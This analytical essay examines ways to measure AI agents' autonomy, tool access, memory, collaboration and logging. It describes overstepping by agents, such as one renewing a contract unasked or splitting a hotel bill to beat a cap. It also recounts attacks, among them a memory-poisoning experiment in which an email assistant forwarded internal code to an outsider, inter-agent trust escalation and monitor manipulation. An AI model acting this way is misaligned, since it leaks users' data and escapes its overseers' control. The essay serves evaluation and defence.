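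The rule is easier to apply than OpenAI's ratings, but someone still has to judge which inputs are untrustworthy and which data is sensitive. The supervision exception also makes it hard to work out a label from a list of tools. Meta labels a travel assistant AB, although it can make reservations and pay deposits, because a human confirms each action and the assistant can visit only web addresses from trusted sources. An assessor who saw only its tools would label it ABC. If the human confirmed actions without reading them, which Meta warns about, the label would stay the same but the protection would be much weaker.

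The rule also doesn't rank powers by severity. Property C covers both editing a draft and wiring a million dollars. Meta classes an internal coding agent as BC, so it can change production systems with little human intervention as long as it reads only trusted data. The agent satisfies the rule but could still delete a live database by mistake. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

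### Classifying 177,000 tools

Stein tried to measure the powers available to agents in general. He searched GitHub, where developers publish code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. He identified 19,388 real servers among 73,338 candidates, and these offered 177,436 tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets, and reasoning tools analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency.

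He also had the model decide whether each server gives access to a narrow environment, such as a single company's service, or a general one, such as the open web. Experts then labelled samples of 100 by hand:

| Classification | Number of experts | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 14 | 81% | 0.7 |
| Broad type of work | 14 | 78% | 0.32 |
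| Narrow or general environment | 6 | 72% | 0.3 |

The kappa of 0.7 for the first classification is much higher than the 0.30 that Cihon and colleagues' raters reached when classifying what actions a whole application can take. The categories differ, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that people find one tool easier to classify than an entire system. It was much less clear whether an environment was narrow or general.

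Action tools made up only 36% of the published tools, but people downloaded them more than the others. Their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. General-purpose tools made up about 14% of the collection, but their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%. Of that, 94% involved action tools, such as those that control a browser or run arbitrary code.

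These figures are based on installations, so they don't show what agents do. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers, and he had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers two tools for reading and eight for writing, each installation adds two perception uses and eight action uses, even if the agent never writes anything. Some of the rise could therefore come from popular servers adding or bundling more action tools. The data also omit private tools and many connections that don't require a download.

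Stein's measure of stakes is weaker than his division of tools into reading and acting. He matched each tool to an occupation and scored the occupation using an American government survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people and their employer. He counted scores below 50 out of 100 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. A tool that processes medical images therefore gets the rating of a medical occupation, although it can't authorise a prescription. Stein acknowledges that tools in high-stakes occupations typically support the less consequential tasks. He leaves it to future work to grade actions by reversibility, duration or how much they change.

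The method works better for one well-defined power, executing payments. The number of servers that can do this rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein, who did this work in a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, suggests that regulators could use such counts as an early signal until they have better data on use. The count doesn't measure how much money agents move, because an unused server adds as much to it as a popular one.

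Any such inventory becomes less informative as general-purpose tools become more common. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious use and risk, but a tool that controls a browser can buy shares, publish a libel or check the weather. Stein expects tool tracking to reveal less and less about particular sectors if the trend continues, and to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed.

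### Granted access and effective reach

An agent may be able to reach more than its granted access suggests. Two permissions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, as OpenAI points out in its enterprise security guide. An agent that can both read sensitive records and send messages outside the company can leak those records, which neither permission would allow alone. Likewise, an agent with a command line and unrestricted internet access may be able to bypass the limits on its other tools. Permissions can also change after someone approves them, such as when an update lets a read-only connection write data.

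OpenAI suggests three ways to describe an agent's reach. The "reachable surface" is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible with all controls in place. The "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

The maximum completed effect is the most promising of these as a measure, at least for money. Suppose an agent may make purchases of less than $100 without confirmation, up to $300 a day. If it needs no other decision until the end of the day, its maximum completed effect on spending is $300. Without the daily limit, it would have no fixed maximum. The figure is useful only if the agent can't spend money except through the purchase tool, so an assessor would also have to check its browser for stored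 card details.

Data is harder to treat this way. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, each of which a human approves before it is sent. The approval limits what the agent can send through that channel, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. Assessors have no unit that would let them add this harm to the $300.

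An agent can also stay within all its limits and still exceed its authority. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The rules may allow both the vendor and the amount, but renewal commits the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Under Google's spending limit, an agent could make a $60 renewal without asking the user. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues asked whether forming a legal contract should always need the user's approval. Such a requirement would prevent the agent from renewing on its own, provided the software could recognise the renewal as a contract.

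### What an assessor can list

Some facts about an agent's powers can go on a list that two competent assessors would fill in almost identically. Others depend on what the agent is for and how bad a mistake would be. Most permissions involve both:

| An assessor can list | An assessor has to judge |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent has, and whether each can read or write | Whether the agent's purpose requires each tool |
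| Which accounts, folders and databases it can reach | How sensitive their contents are, and what the agent could do by combining them |
| How much it can spend per purchase and per day | Whether a loss of that size would be severe for this user |
| Whether a tool has an undo function | Whether undoing the action would repair the harm |

Even the left-hand column takes some work to fill in. For a general-purpose tool, "can write" covers almost anything on the internet, so the entry is accurate but not very informative. Díaz and colleagues want developers to label each action. Those labels would make the list easier to compile, but the assessor would need to test some of them, since a developer can mislabel a tool.

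Reversibility depends on timing and on who bears the loss, so it isn't a simple yes/no property, although Claude judged 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample irreversible. An employee can restore a deleted file from a backup until the backup expires. A shop may refund a mistaken purchase, though the buyer could lose the delivery fee. A second email can correct a false accusation but can't make the recipients forget it. OpenAI notes that reading data may change nothing in the system, but disclosing it can't always be undone, so even a read-only tool can have irreversible effects.

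A developer can replace the general question with a narrower one that has a definite answer. For example, an agent might be allowed to delete files without approval only if the user can restore them for at least 30 days. An assessor can test this by deleting a file and restoring it on the thirtieth day. The rule also fits Shavit and colleagues' advice that actions users can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions they must approve first. The test doesn't cover harm that occurs before the user restores the file, such as a missed court deadline.

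Fit to purpose is harder to define precisely. A developer could write down the agent's purpose and the tools it needs, and an assessor could then check that it has no others. Access to the payroll database is plainly excessive for an agent whose stated purpose is to "file travel expenses", but an agent meant to "help with office work" would pass the check with the same access, because the developer can justify almost any tool for a purpose that broad.

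## Memory, collaboration and visibility of actions

OpenAI's definition of agenticness doesn't mention memory, collaboration with other agents or whether people can see what an agent does. Microsoft lists memory and collaboration as abilities, Google wants developers to make actions and planning observable, and Anthropic has principles on transparency and privacy. Memory and collaboration make a system harder to control, but they make it more agentic only if they help it achieve harder goals or work with less supervision. Visibility mostly affects control rather than agenticness, because a developer can usually switch off an agent's log without changing what the agent does.

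### Memory

If the expense-filing agent learns the nightly hotel cap from one trip and remembers it for the next, it can flag a bill over the cap before the system rejects it, without asking the employee about the policy. OpenAI's scheme would already count this improvement under independent execution, so a separate score for memory would count it twice.

Memory should be considered separately because it affects control. If an agent starts each session afresh, a mistake or an attacker's instruction normally disappears when the session ends. Díaz and colleagues warn that an instruction stored in memory could influence later, unrelated work.

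#### The email assistant

Bryan and colleagues tested this danger on an email assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assistant could reply to an email, ignore it or notify its user, and it decided for itself what to store in memory and when to look there. The researchers planted an instruction in its memory to forward emails about internal code to an outsider. They then gave it 30 emails, ten for each response. The ten that called for a reply tested the attack, because they were all about internal code.

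The assistant forwarded the correspondence in four of the ten cases. In the other six, it replied without checking its memory. When the researchers then told it to search its memory before every reply, it did so each time, and the attack's success rate rose to over 80%. The planted instruction did not noticeably change how the assistant handled unrelated emails, so its user might not have suspected anything.

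The success rate is the product of two shares:

attack success = share of replies preceded by a memory check × share of those checks followed by forwarding

In the first phase this was 4/10 × 4/4, or 40%. In the second phase, the first share rose to 100% and the second share fell to a little over 80%. The assistant had a memory in both phases, so its entry in Microsoft's inventory would be the same each time. The phases differed in how often it used that memory, which is a matter of degree. An assessor could calculate this share from a log of the assistant's tool calls, but only for one harness at a time.

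The share measures how strongly the memory's contents, good or bad, can affect the agent's work. A higher share isn't always worse, because an assistant that checks past correspondence before replying will probably write better replies when its memory is sound.

Four successes in ten cases leave the attack's true success rate very uncertain, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. Bryan and colleagues give neither a count nor an interval for the "over 80%". If they ran the same ten emails once more, at least nine attacks must have succeeded. Exactly nine would give an interval of about 55% to nearly 100%, which overlaps the first. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small samples, gives about a 6% chance of a gap at least that large if the new instruction had no effect. With ten successes, the chance is about 1%.

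The size of the increase is therefore very uncertain. That there was a real increase is more believable than these calculations alone suggest, because the researchers had found out why the first six attacks failed and changed what had caused the failures. But they report results for only one assistant and one model, so the percentages are a poor guide to other agents.

#### Hidden memory and leaks

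It can be hard to show that an agent has no memory. Shavit and colleagues point out that users may assume an agent begins each session as a "blank slate", when it could have stored information on the internet to retrieve later. The expense-filing agent could do the same by leaving itself a note on the company's shared drive. An assessor who found no memory feature would still have to check every place the agent can write to and later read from.

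Even an agent that forgets everything at the end of a session has some memory during the session. Microsoft's testers found that data introduced early in a session could bias an agent's later reasoning without any single step looking wrong. Microsoft recommends limiting how much outside content can influence a session, but a tight limit could also remove information the agent needs for a long task.

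Agents that retain information could also carry sensitive matters from one department to another, which concerns Anthropic. Díaz and colleagues want developers to strictly isolate each user's memory, and potentially to separate contexts for the same user.

Isolation between users is fairly easy to test. An assessor can give the agent an invented fact from one account, then try to retrieve it from another. If 100 independent attempts produce no leak, the assessor can be 95% confident that the leak rate for attempts of that kind is below about 3%. Isolation between contexts is harder to test because someone must decide which contexts should be separate. The hotel cap should carry over from one trip to the next, but an employee's medical reason for changing a flight probably shouldn't appear in a report to their manager.

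Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside validation before an agent stores anything. They also recommend restricting which parts of the system can read or write each memory, and letting users edit what the agent has stored. An assessor could check for each of these controls. But validation would prevent the expense-filing agent from learning the hotel cap until someone or something else confirmed it.

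### Collaboration

Bryan and colleagues classify multi-agent patterns by how the agents divide decisions and work. When Claude hands parts of a job to subagents, the arrangement is closer to their hierarchical pattern than to their collaborative or distributive ones. Anthropic is more concerned that the user can no longer follow the work as a single thread of actions, and it is still exploring how subagents should coordinate.

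An assessor could count the agents, the times they delegate a task, or the permissions they can obtain from one another, but these counts measure different things.

#### Number of agents

The number of agents is a poor measure of agenticness. If the expense-filing agent starts twelve subagents for twelve receipts, it may finish sooner, but the goal and the result are the same. Two assessors might also disagree on the count, because a program that reads receipts could be both an agent and an entry in another agent's list of tools.

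How much control an attacker gains by adding agents to a group depends on how the group makes decisions. In one of Bryan and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker adds ten agents to a system that decides by consensus and instructs them all to vote the same way. If the system had seven honest agents, the attacker would control ten of the 17 votes. Ten subordinates added to a hierarchy would have no votes, although they could still do harm in other ways.

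Adding agents doesn't necessarily improve their checks on one another. Suppose five agents review a claim by majority vote, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single agent. Shavit and colleagues warn that systems with similar training can fail in similar ways, and copies of one model are an extreme case.

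#### Delegation depth

Delegation depth is the number of handovers between the first agent and the one that finally acts. If every agent starts three others, a job has 40 agents after three rounds of delegation (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). In a hierarchy, an assessor can find the depth from a log that records which agent started which. A group that passes work back and forth until its members agree has no fixed depth. When the agents belong to different companies, each company may have a record of only part of the chain.

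The deeper the chain of subagents, the harder a job might be to interrupt. Shavit and colleagues suggest that the original user should be able to shut down every subagent, including those that other subagents started. An assessor could stop a job halfway and check whether any agent continues to act, which would test control directly rather than infer it from depth.

#### Borrowed permissions

A group of agents can also have access that none of its members should have. Microsoft describes a compromised agent that gives a false identity or overstates its permissions to an orchestrator, the agent that assigns tasks. If the orchestrator accepts the claim unchecked, the compromised agent gains access that nobody granted it. For high-risk uses, Microsoft recommends that each message between agents carry a cryptographically verifiable identity. A tester could send the orchestrator a series of false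 claims and count how many it accepts. This test is more useful than counting agents because two testers using the same claims should get similar results.

Research on groups of agents suggests that tests of single agents miss some failures. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined more than 200 records from seven multi-agent frameworks and classed about 37% of the failures as misalignment between agents. That figure is a share of failures, so it doesn't show that a group fails more often than a single agent would on the same work.

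In a simulated marketplace, Microsoft found that smaller models were vulnerable to prompt injection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) found that even models as capable as GPT-5 struggled in networks, where single malicious messages spread. The models and settings differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a network is secure because one agent passed a test on its own.

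### Logged actions

Google's third principle, as Díaz and colleagues describe it, requires an agent's actions to be observable, but its planning only "where feasible". The distinction is useful because an assessor can compare a record of actions with what happened, but has no equivalent record of what went on inside the model.

For example, if the expense system received 50 claims from the agent and the agent's log contains 48 of them, the log is 96% complete for claims. Two assessors with the same records would get the same figure. The method works less well for actions such as reading a web page, which may leave no record that the assessor can obtain outside the log. An assessor could place the agent in a test environment that records everything, but this wouldn't prove that the log is equally complete in ordinary use.

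A log can also record every action but omit important details. An entry that reads "email sent" doesn't show who received the email or what it said. Díaz and colleagues therefore want the log to include the parameters of each tool call, in this case the email's address and text. When there are subagents, the log also needs to identify which agent acted and which one assigned the task.

Bryan and colleagues give an example of what happens without such records. An organisation uses agents to help decide its employees' annual rewards, and some employees sue for discrimination. The organisation has to explain in court how the system reached its decisions, but never captured the data. Shavit and colleagues expect a model to invent plausible reasons for its past behaviour, so asking the agent afterwards would not be a reliable way to reconstruct the data.

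A complete log can be too long to review. Shavit and colleagues noted in 2023 that agents were starting to produce thousands of words of reasoning per action. At 2,000 words per action, the 40-action expense job would generate 80,000 words. An employee reading 250 words a minute would need more than five hours to read the log of a job that took the agent ten minutes. Anthropic's coding agent instead shows a to-do list that users can follow and question while the agent works. Anthropic says it is still working out how much detail to show.

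A second AI system can read the full record, but Shavit and colleagues note that using the same model as the agent could at least double the computing cost. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss misbehaviour by a more capable one. A prompt injection that manipulates the agent can also manipulate the monitor, which might then fail to report the attack.

Visibility can also conflict with privacy. A complete log of the expense-filing agent's work contains receipts, travel dates and perhaps medical details, so it becomes another store of sensitive information. Díaz and colleagues want developers to protect the data in their logs. An assessor therefore has to check who can see the records as well as how complete they are.

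### Visible reasoning

Many language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This makes a system more visible, but Shavit and colleagues also list it among the additions that raise a model's scores on their dimensions of agency, because it helps with strategic reasoning. They call it a "convenient source of truth" about how a system chose an action, but caution that nobody can fully rely on it yet. Early research had found that models sometimes reach their answers without using their written reasoning, so trusting it may give users a false sense of security.

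Anthropic gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reduce customer churn, the rate at which customers leave, and the agent contacts the facilities team about office layouts. The agent explains that customers whose sales representatives sit in a noisy open-plan area have 40% higher churn. The user can check this figure against the company's data, but confirming it wouldn't establish that the agent contacted the facilities team for that reason.

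Faithfulness is therefore much harder to measure than a log's completeness. An assessor could edit the written reasoning and see whether the agent's decision changes. Suppose the expense-filing agent writes that the hotel cap is $200 and flags a $250 bill. If the assessor changes the written cap to $300 and the agent still flags the bill, the sentence probably didn't determine the decision. But the agent might have read the real cap in the expense policy and ignored the altered sentence, so the result would be evidence of unfaithful reasoning rather than proof. The result also might not apply to decisions about other expenses or tasks.

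Shavit and colleagues mention probes of a model's internal representations as an alternative, but say these methods are still at an early stage. They also worry that future systems may perform better when they reason in compressed forms that people can't read. A developer would then have to give up some performance or some visibility. They ask whether all of an agent's reasoning, including its messages to other agents, should have to be in natural language. Such a rule would make the record easier to read, but wouldn't ensure that it showed how the agent actually reached its decisions.

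### What a year of testing changed

The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy was largely forward-looking, whereas version 2.0 draws on the red team's year of attacks on deployed agents. Microsoft also wanted to cover agents that operate graphical interfaces, which had moved from research into real products, and the rapid spread of open-source agent software. A security audit of one such framework, OpenClaw, found 512 vulnerabilities shortly after its launch in January 2026. The seven new categories are:

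| New category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component, such as a plugin, contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that resemble part of the task redirect the agent's final goal |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An orchestrator accepts another agent's false claim about its identity or permissions |
| Visual attack on computer-use agents | Something on screen looks harmless to people but contains instructions for the agent |
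| Session context contamination | Data from early in a session biases later steps |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into the systems that connect agents to tools |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals details such as its tools, its memory or what triggers an approval request |

The last category complicates any score for visibility, because the same details that help an auditor understand an agent can help an attacker plan against it. Microsoft's testers often obtained these details just by asking. A measure that rewarded an agent for revealing as much as possible would reward such leaks. The measure would have to specify the audience, for example by requiring full disclosure to auditors and refusal to strangers.

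Microsoft reports that the year of testing confirmed some of its earlier predictions and falsified others, but it doesn't identify the falsified ones in its announcement. It says testers saw memory poisoning at "high frequency", but it doesn't give a count for this either. The new evidence is a reason to take the danger seriously in deployed agents, but it doesn't narrow the wide interval from the ten-email experiment.

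The announcement doesn't mention the five abilities from the first version, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft has kept or dropped them. Among the new failures, session contamination still corresponds to memory, trust escalation to collaboration, and visual attacks to environment observation. Microsoft also expects further failures as agents acquire "persistent cross-session memory at scale", start other agents autonomously and interact with the physical world. Most of these are increases in abilities already on the 2025 list, so a yes/no inventory would not show them.

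## Whether the dimensions add up to one degree of agenticness

Shavit and colleagues define "the degree of agenticness in a system", as if each system had a single degree, but they give no rule for combining the four components. No rule is needed when only one component changes, since an agent that needs less supervision and is otherwise the same is more agentic. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments of this kind. The researchers kept the system's efficacy, generality and goal complexity constant, so greater agency meant greater autonomy. Real products usually differ in several components, so ranking them requires a way to weigh the components against each other.

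### Facts that count twice

The components overlap, so a simple total would count some facts twice. Reliability can be part of a goal's complexity and is also part of independent execution. Suppose a developer cuts the expense-filing agent's error rate from one claim in twenty to one in a thousand. The agent can now meet a more demanding goal and works more reliably without help. An assessor scoring each component from 1 to 5 might add a point to both, whereas an equally valuable gain in adaptability might add only one point in total. This would unintentionally give reliability double weight.

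Range and duration have the same effect, because each counts towards both goal complexity and environmental complexity. Adaptability overlaps with independent execution, because an agent that can't handle a rejected claim has to ask someone for help.

The components also can't be scored in isolation. An agent that handles taxi receipts without help but needs constant help with foreign hotel bills scores high on independent execution for one goal and low for the other. An accurate description would have to state which goals the agent can achieve, in which surroundings and with how much help.

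### Two systems with no clear order

Two systems can sometimes be ranked without adding up their component scores. If one scores at least as high as the other on every component, and higher on at least one, it is more agentic under any sensible rule. If each scores higher on some component, the scores alone don't determine which is more agentic. With four components that varied independently and never tied, one system would lead on all four in only one pair out of eight. Real components tend to rise together, because a better model can improve several of them, so more than one pair in eight should have a clear order.

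The following scores are invented. The coding agent works on large, difficult programs but makes so many mistakes that a person has to check and approve each step. The ad bidder buys advertising space all day by itself, within a narrow set of rules.

| Invented scores, 1 to 5 | Coding agent | Ad bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | 5 | 2 |
| Environmental complexity | 4 | 2 |
| Adaptability | 4 | 2 |
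| Independent execution | 1 | 5 |
| Average with equal weights | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| Average with half the weight on independent execution | 2.67 | 3.50 |

The bidder overtakes the coding agent when independent execution carries about 37% of the weight and the other components share the rest equally. In his talk, Shavit singled out limited supervision as the most important part of the definition, but he gave no weight for it. A weight of 30% would make it the most important component and still leave the coding agent ahead, while 40% would put the bidder ahead.

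### Why the scores can't simply be added

Even agreed weights wouldn't justify the averages, because the scores are ordinal, meaning that a 4 is higher than a 3 but nobody has established by how much. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* gives the example of a thermoscope, an instrument that ranks temperatures without measuring the gaps between them. Researchers with only its readings shouldn't average them to find out which of two groups of places is hotter. The rule against averaging ordinal scores goes back to a classification of scales that Stevens published in 1946.

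An assessor could relabel the five levels 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10 without changing their order. These labels would suit someone who thinks the step up from the lowest level matters far more than any later step. The coding agent's total would then be 10 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 29, and the bidder's would be 7 + 7 + 7 + 10 = 31. The bidder now has the higher total with equal weights, although neither system has changed.

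Counting the components on which each system leads avoids this problem, since it uses only the order of the scores. By that rule the coding agent wins three to one. But the rule can produce a circle. Suppose three systems tie on independent execution and score as follows on the other components:

| | Goal complexity | Environmental complexity | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
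| System Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| System Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose three AI systems are compared on three components of agency. If X beats Y on two components, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, then counting components doesn't identify a most agentic system. The same cycle can occur when three voters rank three candidates, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting has a counterpart for dimensions. When scores give only the order of the systems on each dimension, no rule for combining them can always produce a consistent ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, including that no single dimension decides everything.

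Philosophers have studied how the dimensions of many ordinary words combine into one degree, a problem that D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call "dimensional aggregation". It is even harder when the dimensions have different kinds of scale, as they would if an assessor combined METR's time horizon in hours with a three-level rating of human involvement. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* argues that an impossibility theorem about such mixtures rests on too restrictive a view of measurement, but it offers little hope of a single method that works in every case. An index of agenticness may therefore be possible, but someone would have to choose and defend the intervals and weights.

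OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, does add up agentic properties in its scoring system for security flaws in AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. The assessor rates ten factors, including autonomy, tools, memory and opacity, at 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them with equal weights. The sum increases the flaw's ordinary severity score, which runs from 0 to 10:

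increase = (10 − ordinary severity) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

OWASP's formula can give two different agents the same increase in score for equally severe flaws. For a flaw with a severity of 6, a factor sum of 5 and the default multiplier of 0.97, the increase is 1.94. One agent might reach a sum of 5 with full ratings for autonomy, tools, natural-language control, changing identities and self-modification. Another might reach it with natural-language control, unpredictability, opacity, memory and links to other agents, even though a human approves all its actions and its tools are read-only. Yet OWASP lists autonomy, tools and natural-language control as the factors that most amplify tool misuse, and the second agent has only one of them. OWASP also warns against averaging the final scores of different flaws because those scores are ordinal, but the ten ratings its formula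 adds up are ordinal too.

### Profiles in place of a total

An assessor can avoid choosing weights by reporting each score separately. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes an "agency profile" by the philosopher Leonard Dung, which covers goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose "agentic profiles" with four dimensions and six levels on each:

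- Autonomy: the capacity to act without external direction or control.
- Efficacy: the ability to perceive the environment and affect it. The level depends on how much the agent can change and whether it works in a simulation, through people or directly in the physical world.
- Goal complexity: how elaborate a goal the agent can form or pursue, including whether it can break the goal into subgoals.
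- Generality: the range of roles, contexts and tasks in which the agent works effectively.

| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Automates one task under direct oversight of the rest | Minor impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
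| 2 | Automates several tasks while a person stands ready to take over | Minor impact through people, or intermediate in a simulation | One goal that needs a more complex series of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks, with human input on critical decisions | Minor physical impact, intermediate through people, or comprehensive in a simulation | A complex goal, split into fairly direct subgoals | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
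| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Intermediate physical impact, or comprehensive through people | Many subgoals that the agent must balance and sequence | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Comprehensive physical impact | Goals that the agent generates without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

One example is a Waymo self-driving car, which gets level 4 for autonomy because it drives without human control, although it may request remote help in unusual cases. It gets level 4 for efficacy because it acts directly on the physical world and its actions are hard to reverse. It also gets level 4 for goal complexity because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic rules. It gets only level 2 for generality because all its tasks are part of driving.

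An average of 3.5 would lose information about oversight, because each level suggests a different kind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that highly autonomous agents may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override them. Direct physical effects call for comprehensive safety measures, and complex goals make it harder to check whether the agent is doing what people want. The low generality score suggests that rules specific to driving may be enough.

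| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Only three of the six pairs have a clear order. Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, each system ranks higher on at least one dimension. For example, Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality.

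These profiles fix one overlap in OpenAI's scheme by separating the range of goals from their complexity. They also include an agent's effects on the world, which OpenAI's components leave out. But the efficacy score combines two scales, so, like a total, it can give different agents the same score. For example, a minor physical impact and an intermediate impact through people both count as level 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the weights may need adjusting. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly objects to single scales of autonomy because autonomy itself has several dimensions.

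Some software agents also fit none of the three environments. An agent that transfers money through a bank's software isn't in a simulation, needs no human intermediary and touches nothing physical. Claude's level 3 rating obscures this problem, because the paper places Claude mainly in the category for impact through people while noting that it can act more directly through other software. ChatGPT-3.5's score for goal complexity is also hard to justify. Level 3 requires an agent to split a complex goal into subgoals, but the paper says the model lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are sufficiently complex. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report no test of whether independent raters would agree on the levels, and they call choosing and validating metrics a significant undertaking.

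The choice of dimensions is open to dispute too. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Only independent operation closely resembles one of OpenAI's components. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) considers separating the dimensions useful for governance, but points out that a system's profile across them doesn't settle what type of agency it has. An entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it isn't a moral agent, so a high score doesn't determine its legal position.

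### Where the agent begins and ends

A profile still assumes that assessors know which system they are rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when one agent becomes a different agent, because a new tool can change the profile while the model stays the same. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the difficulty affects the very question of whether something is an agent. The answer, they claim, always depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer has to make. Their argument runs as follows:

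1. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.
2. Most systems have several plausible boundaries. An observer can count a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. Important quantities, such as the agent's best strategy, can change with the boundary.
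3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. The same analysis can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.
4. Any system that produces outputs can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, for instance that the description must be useful.
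5. Adaptation depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.
6. Agency requires all four conditions, and each depends on a choice of this kind, so agency does too.

The expense-filing agent's degree of agency also depends on what counts as part of the system and what counts as its goal. If the system is only the model, it writes text and other software files the claims. If the system includes the harness and tools, it files the claims itself. If it also includes the employee who approves them, the approvals are internal steps and the system needs no outside supervision. An agent that splits a hotel bill to get under the nightly cap succeeds if its goal is to get claims accepted, but fails if its goal is to follow the expense policy.

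Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and offer no formal proof. Some of their premises are also weaker than the conclusion. For example, they claim that two plausible sets of variables give opposite answers about the source of an action only in some cases. The argument shows that the frame can change the answer, but reasonable frames may still agree about many systems.

Enactivist theories, as Fourie describes them, raise another objection to the step about boundaries. They ground agency in the organisation of living things and hold that a real agent maintains its own boundary, so an observer doesn't get to choose it. If that is right, the step fails for organisms. The objection is little help in ranking AI products, because supporters of the theory have concluded that current language models aren't agents at all.

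A regulator can respond more practically by stipulating the frame of reference. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. A rule could define the system as the model, its harness and every tool it can use without a person's help, and the goal as the task the user entered. Assessors would then be examining the same thing. This is compatible with *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, whose argument requires someone to choose a frame but leaves open how to choose it well.

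The stipulated boundary could still be a bad one. If it left out memory supplied by another company, a deployer could lower its agent's rating by buying memory instead of building it. The large gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much such a component can matter. Setting a boundary also doesn't determine how to weight the dimensions, so it would still be unclear whether the coding agent or the ad bidder is more agentic.

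### What the degree is for

In a footnote to OpenAI's white paper, Shavit and colleagues write that many or all of their practices apply under many other definitions of agents and agency. This defends the practices well against disputes over definitions, because a company can require approval for a large payment, keep a record of it and make sure someone can stop the agent, whichever definition it prefers.

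But if the practices don't depend on the definition, they don't depend on the degree of agenticness either. The white paper usually justifies a precaution by a narrower condition. Approval matters most when a mistake would do serious damage, and outsiders might demand to know who is behind an agent when private data or money is at stake. An ad-bidding agent could meet both conditions even if its total agenticness were low.

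Shavit and colleagues rely more on a single degree of agenticness in their predictions. Besides their warning about hard-coded restrictions, they see a risk that some people will lose the ability to shut their systems down as agenticness increases. In his talk, Shavit said that the problems essentially increase in proportion to how agentic a system is. A literal proportion would require a total score with a zero point and equal units, which the definition doesn't provide. Read loosely, the statement is still reasonable advice to reconsider the precautions whenever a component of agenticness increases. Developers can follow that advice without calculating anything, for example when they give an agent a browser or let it run overnight.

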